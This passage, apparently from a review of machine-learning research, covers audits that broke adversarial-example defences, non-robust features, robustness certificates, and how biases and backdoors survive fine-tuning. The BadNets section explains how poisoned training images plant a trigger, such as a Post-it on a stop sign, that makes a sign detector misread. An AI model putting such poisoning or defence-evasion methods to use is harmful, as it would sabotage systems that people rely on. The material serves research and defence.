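Thermometer encoding, for example, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The code stays constant over a range of brightness and then jumps, so an attack has no gradient, or slope, to follow. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong, but following them over many steps still reduced the network's accuracy from 50% to zero.

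Another defence resized each picture at random and added random padding before classifying it. An attack designed for one random arrangement often failed on the next. The defence's designers considered an attack over many more arrangements and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew a few random arrangements $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at each step and followed the average gradient:

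$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f\big(t_i(x)\big)$$

A change that works on average across the arrangements usually also works on a new one. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though the auditors counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten trials.

PixelDefend first used a separate network to "purify" the picture by making it more typical of the training data. This took so many computational steps that the gradient vanished before it reached the pixels. Athalye and colleagues used another approximation to bypass these steps and reduced the accuracy from 46% to 9%.

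The two defences that did not hide the gradient were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a closely related method, and the auditors could not disprove the claims for either. But they pointed out that adversarial training was hard to scale up to ImageNet, and that training against changes capped at each pixel gives only limited protection when the attacker's changes are measured in another way.

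Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and another is an attack that fails even when it may change the picture without limit. They warned that the signs might not catch every case, but others began to treat them as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. A defence can pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to a hidden gradient.

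Combining defences did not solve the problem either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on several combinations of weak defences and finds that the combinations were not much stronger than the individual defences.

### Thirteen more defences

Researchers tested almost none of the defences published up to 2017 against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The share tested this way rose to about a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues also examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and found a stronger attack on every one.

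They had chosen the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the makers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked. The makers of the other did not reply.

This time the attackers needed no new techniques. The original evaluations had included adaptive attacks, but often they reused attacks that had beaten an earlier defence without rethinking them for the new one. Some attacks ran for too few steps, and others maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack any closer to success.

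A defence called k-winners-take-all kept only the largest values in each network layer and set the rest to zero. Its designers meant this to make the gradient unusable, since a tiny change in the picture alters which values are kept. They tested it with adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest attack that didn't use gradients. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. Tramèr's team averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture to smooth out the jumps, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

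Another defence added noise to an input and measured how the network's scores shifted. In its original evaluation, it detected 71.4% of adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that it was detecting side effects of standard attacks. Some of these attacks produce examples that the network classifies with unusually high confidence, while others stop as soon as the predicted category changes, which leaves the example unusually sensitive to noise. To avoid both effects, Tramèr's team altered an input until its scores matched those of a normal picture from another category. With some averaging over the noise, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected none of the examples.

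Tramèr and colleagues expected one defence to hold because it looked so sound. It paired a classifier with ten detectors, one per category, and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted category gave a low score. Its designers had tested it with an attack that raised the detectors' scores but didn't ensure that the predicted category's score rose. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong category at a time and cut the accuracy from 30% to 11%.

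The table compares the accuracy of several defences under the original attacks and under the auditors' attacks. The figures for random resizing are for ImageNet, and the rest are for CIFAR-10. All the attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 steps of brightness. ME-Net removes random pixels and reconstructs the picture.

| Defence | Audit | Original attack | Auditors' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
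| Thermometer encoding | 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 32% |
| Classifier with ten detectors | 2020 | 30% | 11% |

The three rows that combine adversarial training with another defence show worse results than adversarial training alone, which kept more than 40% accuracy in comparable tests. The other defence weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

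Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. Researchers later went through similar rounds of attack and repair with Go programs and language models.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Neither audit explains why the weakness exists in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it comes from patterns in the data that are useful for classification but too faint or strange for people to notice. Suppose there are two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is a number computed from the picture, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

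$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards it as much as an equally useful robust feature.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For each picture, they chose another category, made a small adversarial change that led an ordinary network to put the picture in that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might be relabelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

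The new network learned something useful from the adversarial changes, which suggests that they were not just meaningless noise that happened to upset one network. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10% and ordinary training gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for ordinary training. The imperceptible changes were the only thing in the training pictures that consistently matched the labels, and what the network learned from them carried over to normal photographs.

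In that version, the new category was random. Gabriel Goh, one of several researchers who examined the work, found that a small amount of ordinary visible information could leak into the labels, because the adversarial change might slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new category. A second version of the experiment, in which the researchers assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, largely answers this objection. Every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat", so a network that learned from the visible animal would call real dogs cats. A network trained on these labels still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

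In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built pictures that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network had considerable resistance to attack, although it was not trained on any adversarial examples. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

The same idea could explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would pick up similar faint patterns. When the researchers trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives another possible reason. It proves that, under its mathematical model of how pictures arise, any two classifiers that are both nearly always right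 must share some adversarial changes, whatever features they use.

A failure that seems inexplicable can thus be a consistent response to something real in the data. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which changes shouldn't matter. If a network relies on patterns that people can't recognise, a heat map that looks like a sensible explanation has probably left some of them out.

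The experiment does not show that these patterns hold beyond the dataset, because the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. Some of the patterns could be by-products of how people gathered and processed the photographs, like the padding around the aeroplanes in PASCAL. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes instead that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) provides some support. It averages the adversarial changes computed from several networks and finds shapes that people can recognise, including a frog. The frog would be hard to explain if the changes exploited only artefacts of the dataset.

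*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary visual features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, which is a stricter test than success at one labelled task.

Non-robust features can't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to flaws in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, but claim that useful non-robust features would keep networks vulnerable even if someone removed all the bugs.

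### Proofs of robustness

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because a better attack may succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. Athalye and colleagues left two defences out of their audit because both came with such proofs.

For the linear classifier described earlier, the proof takes one line. Changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ moves the score by at most $\epsilon \sum |w_i|$, so the answer cannot flip as long as that is smaller than the score itself. The hypothetical cat photograph scored 3, and the absolute values of the weights added up to about 1,505. The answer therefore cannot flip if each pixel changes by less than 3 ÷ 1,505, or about 0.002, which is half a step of brightness.

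Deep networks need a more general bound. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown in 2013 how to calculate, for each layer, the largest factor $L_k$ by which it can magnify a change in its input. The whole network cannot magnify a change by more than the product of these factors. If the top score leads the next by a margin $g$, no change whose total length is below

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\prod_k L_k}$$

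can alter the answer. Their bounds for AlexNet's eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation steps between layers. With a margin of 10, the certificate would cover changes with a total length of about 0.000009. Altering one pixel by a single step of brightness is already more than 400 times larger.

Such a large bound makes the proof useless, but it does not mean that small adversarial changes exist, because the layers need not all magnify the same change at once. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large factors during training, so that the same calculation would prove more about the resulting network. The certificate would still guarantee only that the answer stays the same within the stated distance of a particular picture, even if that answer is wrong, as when the network mislabels a photograph of a cow on a beach.

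## Biases that survived fine-tuning, 2017 to 2022

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode whatever the source model learned, and a fault in those weights remains unless the new training removes it. Developers may assume that fine-tuning on images without spurious correlations produces a model that doesn't rely on them, but the model can still inherit that reliance from the source model.

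### A sticker on a stop sign

Early evidence against the assumption came from research on sabotage. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an attacker who supplies an unwitting user with a model containing a backdoor trigger. To plant the trigger, the attacker adds a pattern to copies of some training pictures, gives those copies wrong labels, and trains the network as usual. This requires no special access to the network's design.

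Testing on held-out pictures does not reveal the trigger, because none of them contain it. Gu and colleagues put a small bright mark in the corner of some MNIST training digits and labelled each marked digit as the next one up. The resulting network misread 0.48% of unmarked test digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the marked digits. It misread more than 99% of marked digits as the next one up, as the attacker intended.

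They then trained traffic-sign detectors on 8,612 US road pictures, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. One detector classified 90% of stop signs that had a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck to it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The researchers tested whether a trigger could outlast a change of task, using a detector trained to give a random wrong label to any US sign with the yellow square. It classified 86.4% of clean signs correctly, but only 1.3% of signs with the square. They then adapted it to Swedish signs, as a user unaware of the trigger might. The Swedish dataset sorts signs into five categories instead of three. They kept the convolutional layers, which compute the features, and retrained the three layers after them from scratch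 on Swedish pictures without yellow squares. They repeated this with a US detector trained without the trigger for comparison.

| Source of the Swedish detector | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

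The square lowered the honest detector's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the backdoored detector's by 13.3. The trigger therefore still worked, but its effect was much weaker than in the US detector, where it had eliminated nearly all the correct answers. The backdoored model did slightly better than the honest one on clean signs, so a user who compared the two on held-out pictures would have chosen the backdoored one.

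Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the square was present. The same neurons responded to squares on Swedish signs. Multiplying the weights that feed into them made the trigger stronger, as the last two rows of the table show. With those weights multiplied by 20, the detector's accuracy on signs with the square was 25 points below the honest detector's. But this also lowered its accuracy on clean signs, which a user might notice.

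### Why clean data can leave a bias untouched

Salman and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain how a fault can survive. For an input $x$ and weights $w$, the classifier converts the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a target example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, which is either 0 or 1, the gradient of the usual error measure is

$$\big(\sigma(w \cdot x_i) - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

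The part in brackets is a single number, the gap between the predicted probability and the label. Each step of training therefore changes the weights by a multiple of the example itself. However many steps the developer runs, the final weights are the source weights plus some combination of target examples:

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{source}} + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

Now take a direction $v$ that is absent from the target data, in the sense that $v \cdot x_i = 0$ for every example. The sum contributes nothing in that direction, so

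$$w_{\text{final}} \cdot v = w_{\text{source}} \cdot v$$

If the source model responded strongly to $v$, the adapted model responds exactly as strongly.

Such directions must exist whenever the target task has fewer examples than each input has numbers, which is normal for pictures. The Oxford Flowers dataset, a common target task, has 2,040 training pictures, while a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A linear classifier on raw pixels would keep its old response in at least 148,488 independent directions.

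In a simple hypothetical example of this effect, each input is two numbers. The first is 1 for a sheep and −1 for a goat. The second is 1 if the picture contains a yellow square and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier outputs the probability of a sheep, and the source model has weights (0.5, 3), so it relies heavily on the square. The target dataset has no squares, so every sheep is (1, 0) and every goat is (−1, 0).

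For the first sheep, the score is 0.5 and the sheep probability is 62%, which is 0.38 too low. With a step size of 1, training raises the first weight by 0.38 × 1, to 0.88, and the second by 0.38 × 0, so it stays at 3. Suppose the developer continues until the weights are (1.5, 3). A goat without a square then has a score of −1.5 and a sheep probability of 18%, so the classifier correctly answers "goat". A goat with a square is (−1, 1). Its score is −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 and its sheep probability is 82%, so the classifier wrongly answers "sheep". This classifier would still get a perfect score on a test that used only pictures without squares.

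Weight decay, a common addition to training, would weaken the inherited response. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whether or not the data make any use of that weight. With step size $\eta$ and decay rate $\lambda$, the second weight after $t$ steps is

$$3\,(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$$

If training on the target data keeps the first weight at 1.5, the square stops changing the answer once the second weight drops below 1.5. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01 and weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.0005, this takes about 139,000 steps. Fine-tuning on a small dataset usually takes far fewer. In one of Salman and colleagues' experiments, on dogs and cats, it lasted about 100 steps and used weaker decay than in this example.

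Target data that contain the square can correct the second weight much faster. The predicted probability for a goat with a square is 0.82 too high, so one step of size 1 lowers the weight by 0.82. A sheep with a square already has a score of 4.5 and a probability of 99%, so it raises the weight by only about 0.01. If squares are equally common on sheep and goats, the weight falls towards zero. If they appear only on sheep, or not at all, training does not reduce it. A developer who wants to remove the bias therefore needs target pictures in which the square appears equally often with both animals.

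The exact result holds only for a linear classifier, but part of the argument applies to deep networks. In any layer, the gradient for a weight is an error signal multiplied by the activity of the neuron that feeds it, so if a neuron is inactive on every target picture, its outgoing weights get no update. This probably explains the result with the Swedish signs. The retrained layers started from random weights, and the square-detecting neurons had nothing to respond to during retraining, so their outgoing weights would have stayed close to their random starting values. When a square appeared, those neurons would have fed arbitrary numbers into the decision. Fine-tuning the whole network can change its response to a square even if no target picture contains one, because changes made to the earlier layers for other reasons can also affect that response.

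### The yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Salman and colleagues next tested the idea on deep networks. They added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog categories (10% of them, for example) and left the labels correct, whereas the usual backdoor relies on wrong labels. The square became a spurious sign of a dog, like the copyright tag on the PASCAL horses. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on these pictures and adapted it to other image datasets that had no squares.

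They measured the effect by the attack success rate, the probability that adding the trigger to a correctly classified picture makes the classifier wrong:

$$\Pr\big[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; C(x) = y\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $T(x)$ is the picture with the trigger added, and $y$ is the correct label. If a classifier gets 900 pictures right and adding the square makes it wrong on 180 of them, the rate is 20%. A yellow square also hides part of the picture, so it will cause some new errors even in a model adapted from an unaltered ImageNet network. The researchers therefore ran the same test on such models, and repeated each comparison five times with different random seeds.

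With fixed-feature transfer, the square caused more errors in the models from the altered source on all the target datasets. The effect was smaller but still present with full-network fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues also adapted several other standard network designs to CIFAR-10. The trigger again carried over in fixed-feature transfer, but with full-network fine-tuning, all of these networks resisted it better than ResNet-18 did. The main experiments may therefore overstate how well a planted trigger survives when every layer can change.

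Placing the square on more of the dog pictures made the source model more sensitive to it. But the bias carried over to the adapted models even when only a small fraction of the source pictures had the square, and a larger fraction did not reliably make it worse. Salman and colleagues call this surprising. One possible reason is that the source model's last layer holds much of the link between the square and "dog", and transfer discards that layer. The earlier layers may learn to detect the square from a few examples, and only this ability passes to the new model. If so, removing most of the affected pictures from a source dataset might do little to reduce the bias in models built on it.

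The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to the target pictures of every category, so that the square was unrelated to the label. This worked with full-network fine-tuning, but some of the bias remained with fixed features.

In the two-number example, the square had its own number, so balanced data should be enough even when only the last layer changes. But a frozen feature might respond to both a pointed ear and a yellow square. The last layer then cannot use that feature to detect ears without also picking up squares, unless it can find another feature that cancels the square out. If all the layers can change, training can separate the two.

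### People with dogs, and the age of faces

A developer who did not suspect sabotage would hardly worry about an artificial feature like a yellow square, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with features that occur naturally in photographs. They selected pictures of dogs and cats from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects. They chose a source dataset in which people appeared mainly with the dogs, and a comparison dataset with no people. The model trained on the biased pictures was more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in view.

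The team adapted both models using 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people. The model from the biased source remained highly sensitive to people, whether the researchers retrained only its last layer or the whole network. By the linear argument, the target dataset could not correct the bias because it contained no people, though a developer might consider it clean for the same reason. The comparison source model also reacted slightly to pictures with people, though it had never been trained on any. The researchers suspected that other objects in those pictures were responsible, so the evidence for transfer is the difference between the two models.

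The next experiment used CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits that overrepresents older men and younger women. Salman and colleagues exaggerated this imbalance in a source dataset of 10,000 faces and trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. Labeling every man "old" and every woman "young" would have been correct for 80% of these faces. The researchers then adapted the network to three target datasets, each with equal numbers of old and young faces.

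| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparison source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target with women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target with 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target with 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

After training on a target dataset of only women, the network pretrained on the biased source was still more likely to label men old and women young. Adding men to the target dataset shifted the balance of errors between the sexes, depending on the proportion of each, but on all three datasets this network depended more on a person's sex than the one pretrained on the comparison source. This was true whether the whole network was fine-tuned or its features were kept fixed.

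Balanced target data and full-network fine-tuning had together removed the yellow-square bias, but they did not remove the biases for sex and age, even though the last target dataset was perfectly balanced. Salman and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cues for sex and age overlap in a face (hair, skin and make-up can bear on both), so separating them may be harder for a network than ignoring a square in the corner. Training also stops correcting a bias once the network classifies the target faces correctly, since there is no error left to reduce. Balancing may still work in other cases. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct inherited bias.

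### Fences and tennis balls

The last group of experiments looked for biases that ordinary ImageNet models already had, rather than biases the researchers had created or strengthened. Salman and colleagues picked features that were each typical of one ImageNet category and easy to lay over any picture, such as a chain-link pattern for "chainlink fence" and a yellow circle for "tennis ball". When they laid the chain-link pattern over all the ImageNet pictures, the model predicted "chainlink fence" much more often. Similarly, the yellow circle shifted its predictions towards "tennis ball", and a hat shifted them towards "cowboy hat".

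CIFAR-10 has none of these categories. Its ten labels include aeroplanes, frogs and ships, so a model adapted to it cannot output "tennis ball". The researchers still laid the patterns over its test pictures and counted how often each model gave each label. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 spread their outputs almost evenly across the ten labels, matching the distribution of correct labels. Models adapted from ImageNet gave certain labels far more often than others, under both fixed-feature transfer and full-network fine-tuning. The chain-link pattern also skewed the outputs of models adapted to recognise birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the yellow circle did the same for aircraft, birds and scenes.

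The comparison with training from scratch rules out the possibility that the strange pattern would confuse any classifier. Both models had the same target data and were tested on the same altered pictures, so the difference must come from the earlier training. It is less certain which part of that training was responsible. ImageNet's fence category could have made the network sensitive to fences, or ImageNet could have made it more responsive to fine repeated textures in general. Training a source model on ImageNet without the fence pictures would help to separate these explanations.

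The count of answers is also an incomplete measure, because a model that made many mistakes but spread them evenly over the ten categories would look unaffected. The skewed counts are good evidence that the adapted models changed their answers systematically, but the models trained from scratch may also have become less accurate despite their even counts.

### How common and how general the effect is

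These experiments were not designed to measure how often an inherited bias causes a mistake, which a developer deciding whether to use a source model would want to know. The researchers chose patterns they expected to work and laid them over every test picture, but few real photographs of frogs have a chain-link fence across them. Estimating the harm in practice would require knowing which biases a source model has, how often the relevant features occur in use, and how often they change the answer. The MS-COCO and CelebA experiments come closer to ordinary use, since people and faces are common in photographs, but in those experiments the researchers had made the original bias stronger.

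Other evidence on image models is scarce. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review of fairness research, notes that most work on bias transfer concerns language and names Salman and colleagues as the exception in computer vision. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) studied how much classifiers rely on where things are in a picture. It found slightly less of this bias in fine-tuned models than in models trained from scratch, so a source model can evidently reduce one bias while passing on another.

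*From Global to Local* (2025) examined social bias in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A version that did better on pictures of lighter-skinned people than on those of darker-skinned people did not necessarily show the same gap when used in a system that answered questions about pictures. A source model's bias on its own task may therefore be a poor predictor of the adapted model's bias.

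The evidence from language models is mixed as well. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) concludes that earlier work had not shown significant transfer of bias from pretrained language models through fine-tuning. Several of the studies it reviews found only a weak correlation between the biases of models such as BERT, an early language model, and their biases in working out whom a pronoun refers to. These results may still be consistent with the experiments on images. A correlation across models measures whether the more biased source models become the more biased adapted ones, and the many other differences between models can obscure that relationship. Salman and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed mainly in their source data, which makes a causal effect easier to detect but shows less about how much it matters among models in general use.

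It is also uncertain whether the ResNet-18 results hold for current models, which are much larger. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. The model showed a bias towards a particular answer on 17.8% of prompts after pretraining and 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had introduced many new biases. The deeper a bias ran in the fine-tuned model, the more often it matched the answer the pretrained model had preferred. Where the bias was shallower, the fine-tuned model more often gave a new answer that matched a pattern repeated in the fine-tuning examples.

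## Whether new training data can overwrite an inherited bias, 2022 to 2026

Researchers disagree about how much a source model's biases matter after fine-tuning. Some hold that the biases persist because the adapted model starts from biased features. If so, it would be best to correct the few source models that many developers reuse. Others hold that fine-tuning overwrites what the source model learned, so the adapted model's biases depend on the target data. In that case, each developer has to correct their own dataset.

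Salman and colleagues provide the best evidence that an inherited bias can survive new training data. Their classifiers still relied on a person's sex after they fine-tuned the full network on a balanced set of faces. Some of the best evidence that new data can overwrite a bias comes from language models.

### Biographies and comments

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether the stereotypes a language model picks up in pretraining turn into discrimination after fine-tuning. They adapted RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to two tasks. The first was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography, using a dataset of over 400,000 biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was to label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless.

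For the biographies, the researchers measured discrimination in each occupation $y$ by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\,\text{she}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{y,\,\text{he}}}$$

where TPR is the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier labels correctly. A ratio of 1 means that it does equally well for both pronouns. For the comments, they measured how often the classifier flagged harmless comments that mention a particular group.

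They then tried to remove the bias before fine-tuning, with a method called SentDebias. It finds the directions $v_j$ in which the model's internal representation $h$ of a text varies with gender, and subtracts them:

$$\hat h = h - \gamma \sum_j \langle h, v_j\rangle\, v_j$$

The method reduced RoBERTa's tendency to pair certain occupations with "he" or "she", but it hardly changed the finished classifier, which was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

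Even skipping pretraining made little difference to the biography classifier's biases. Across the 28 occupations, the biases with and without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93, and their size changed very little. In a regression across all the versions, the share of "she" biographies in an occupation explained far more of the classifier's bias than RoBERTa's original stereotypes did. The stereotypes mattered somewhat more in the toxicity task, though still less than the fine-tuning data.

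Pretraining did limit what simple corrections to the data could achieve. Balancing the pronouns within each occupation had almost no effect on the pretrained classifier. Steed and colleagues also deleted every comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms. Without pretraining, the resulting biases had little relation to the original ones (a correlation of 0.09), but with pretraining the correlation was 0.93. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, which the researchers suspect RoBERTa had learned from hostile uses of the word on the web.

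### Correcting the source model on a related task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with correcting the source model. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset, with a penalty for relying on words such as "Muslim". If $\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the model's prediction when word $w$ is removed from text $x$, training minimised

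$$\text{error} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then replaced the last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second dataset, without the penalty.

The table shows results for two datasets, one from the social network Gab and one from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. Each figure is the sum, across the group names tested, of the gap between the false-alarm rate for sentences containing that name and the overall false-alarm rate. Lower figures are better.

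| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement from the extra round came from the additional hate-speech data. The penalty added less than two points, which is within the variation between runs for Gab. It had a clearer effect when both rounds used halves of the Gab dataset, lowering the figure from 17.7 to 10.0. Mitigation can therefore transfer, but penalising the words during the final round worked much better.

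The benefit was also less reliable when Jin and colleagues corrected several biases at once. In a test that transferred a model from predicting occupations to working out whom a pronoun refers to, the extra round of training increased gender bias, and mitigation undid only part of the increase. Freezing the corrected model, which might be expected to preserve the correction, increased bias in two of three tests. The researchers suggest that a frozen model is less flexible and so relies on simple spurious cues.

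Their method trains the whole network on a related task, whereas SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the network's output. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible because in both, fine-tuning partly overwrote what pretraining had left.

### Small changes to the target data

For images, Wang and Russakovsky make the strongest case for adjusting the target data. They trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women, and one each to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 CelebA portraits to recognise a different attribute, and compared the false positive rates for women and men.

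The network trained on gender produced more bias than the others for four of 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Models were more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was hard to see, when it was strongly linked to gender in the target data, and when there were few target pictures. The choice of source model stopped affecting the bias at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

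The researchers next fine-tuned ordinary pretrained models on altered versions of the target data. In their test set, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The table shows how a model built on MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, performed when they raised that share in the 1,024 training pictures. The last column is the false-positive rate for men minus the rate for women.

| Women's share of training faces with eye bags | AUC | Gap in false positives |
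|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

A modest change to the training data removed over 40% of the gap with no measurable loss of performance, and a larger one removed nearly all of it but lowered AUC by 0.03. Weighting existing pictures more heavily, which requires no new data, was less effective. At 40%, it left a gap of 17 points. With only 128 training pictures, stronger changes were necessary.

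Part of the original 46-point gap came from the training data, in which men made up 80% of the faces with eye bags, rather than from MoCo. The experiment therefore shows how to reduce the total bias, which is what matters to a developer, but not how much of it was inherited.

Wang and Russakovsky also studied underrepresentation, in which the source data lack one form of a category. For example, a source model might have been trained to recognize blond hair but not brown, while the target category "light hair" covers both. When they raised the missing form from 10% to 30% of the positive target examples, the model matched one pretrained on that form in six of 12 cases with 128 pictures, and in eight of 12 with 1,024.

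A similar effect appeared with photographs of household objects from around the world. When a tenth of the 128 fine-tuning pictures came from this collection, a model pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on a more geographically diverse dataset scored 13.1%. Doubling the share to a fifth raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%. The other model would probably have improved too, so better fine-tuning data can outweigh a worse pretrained model, but the choice of pretrained model still matters.

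### Why these results can all hold

Wang and Russakovsky think they reached a different conclusion from Salman and colleagues because Salman and colleagues froze some layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square experiment, where balanced data neutralised the bias only when the whole network could change. It does not fit the face experiment, where the bias survived fine-tuning of the whole network on 10,000 balanced portraits. For eye bags, the source model stopped mattering with fewer than half as many images. One possible reason is that Salman and colleagues' source model had already learned to judge age partly by sex, and the target task was also to judge age. Its features for age and sex may have been harder to separate than those of a network trained on gender alone.

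Whether the target data contain the biased feature seems to matter more. The bias survived where the feature was missing. Salman and colleagues' pictures of dogs and cats had no people in them, and the edited comments had no identity terms. But the biographies in Steed and colleagues' experiment were full of gendered language even without pronouns, so the classifier could relearn the bias after SentDebias had removed it.

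The kind of pretraining may also affect whether a bias persists. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that models pretrained on labelled collections such as ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, were more likely to keep their biases than models pretrained without labels, regardless of the dataset used for finetuning.

The successful corrections also required knowing what to correct. Wang and Russakovsky had a gender label for every face, and Jin and colleagues had a list of words to penalise. Developers have no such labels or lists for features they have never noticed, and some features that source models pass on are invisible to people.

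### Traces of the camera and the file

A digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and the software that saved it. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail and leaves small regular patterns in the pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 pretrained encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict the camera and processing settings from the features alone.

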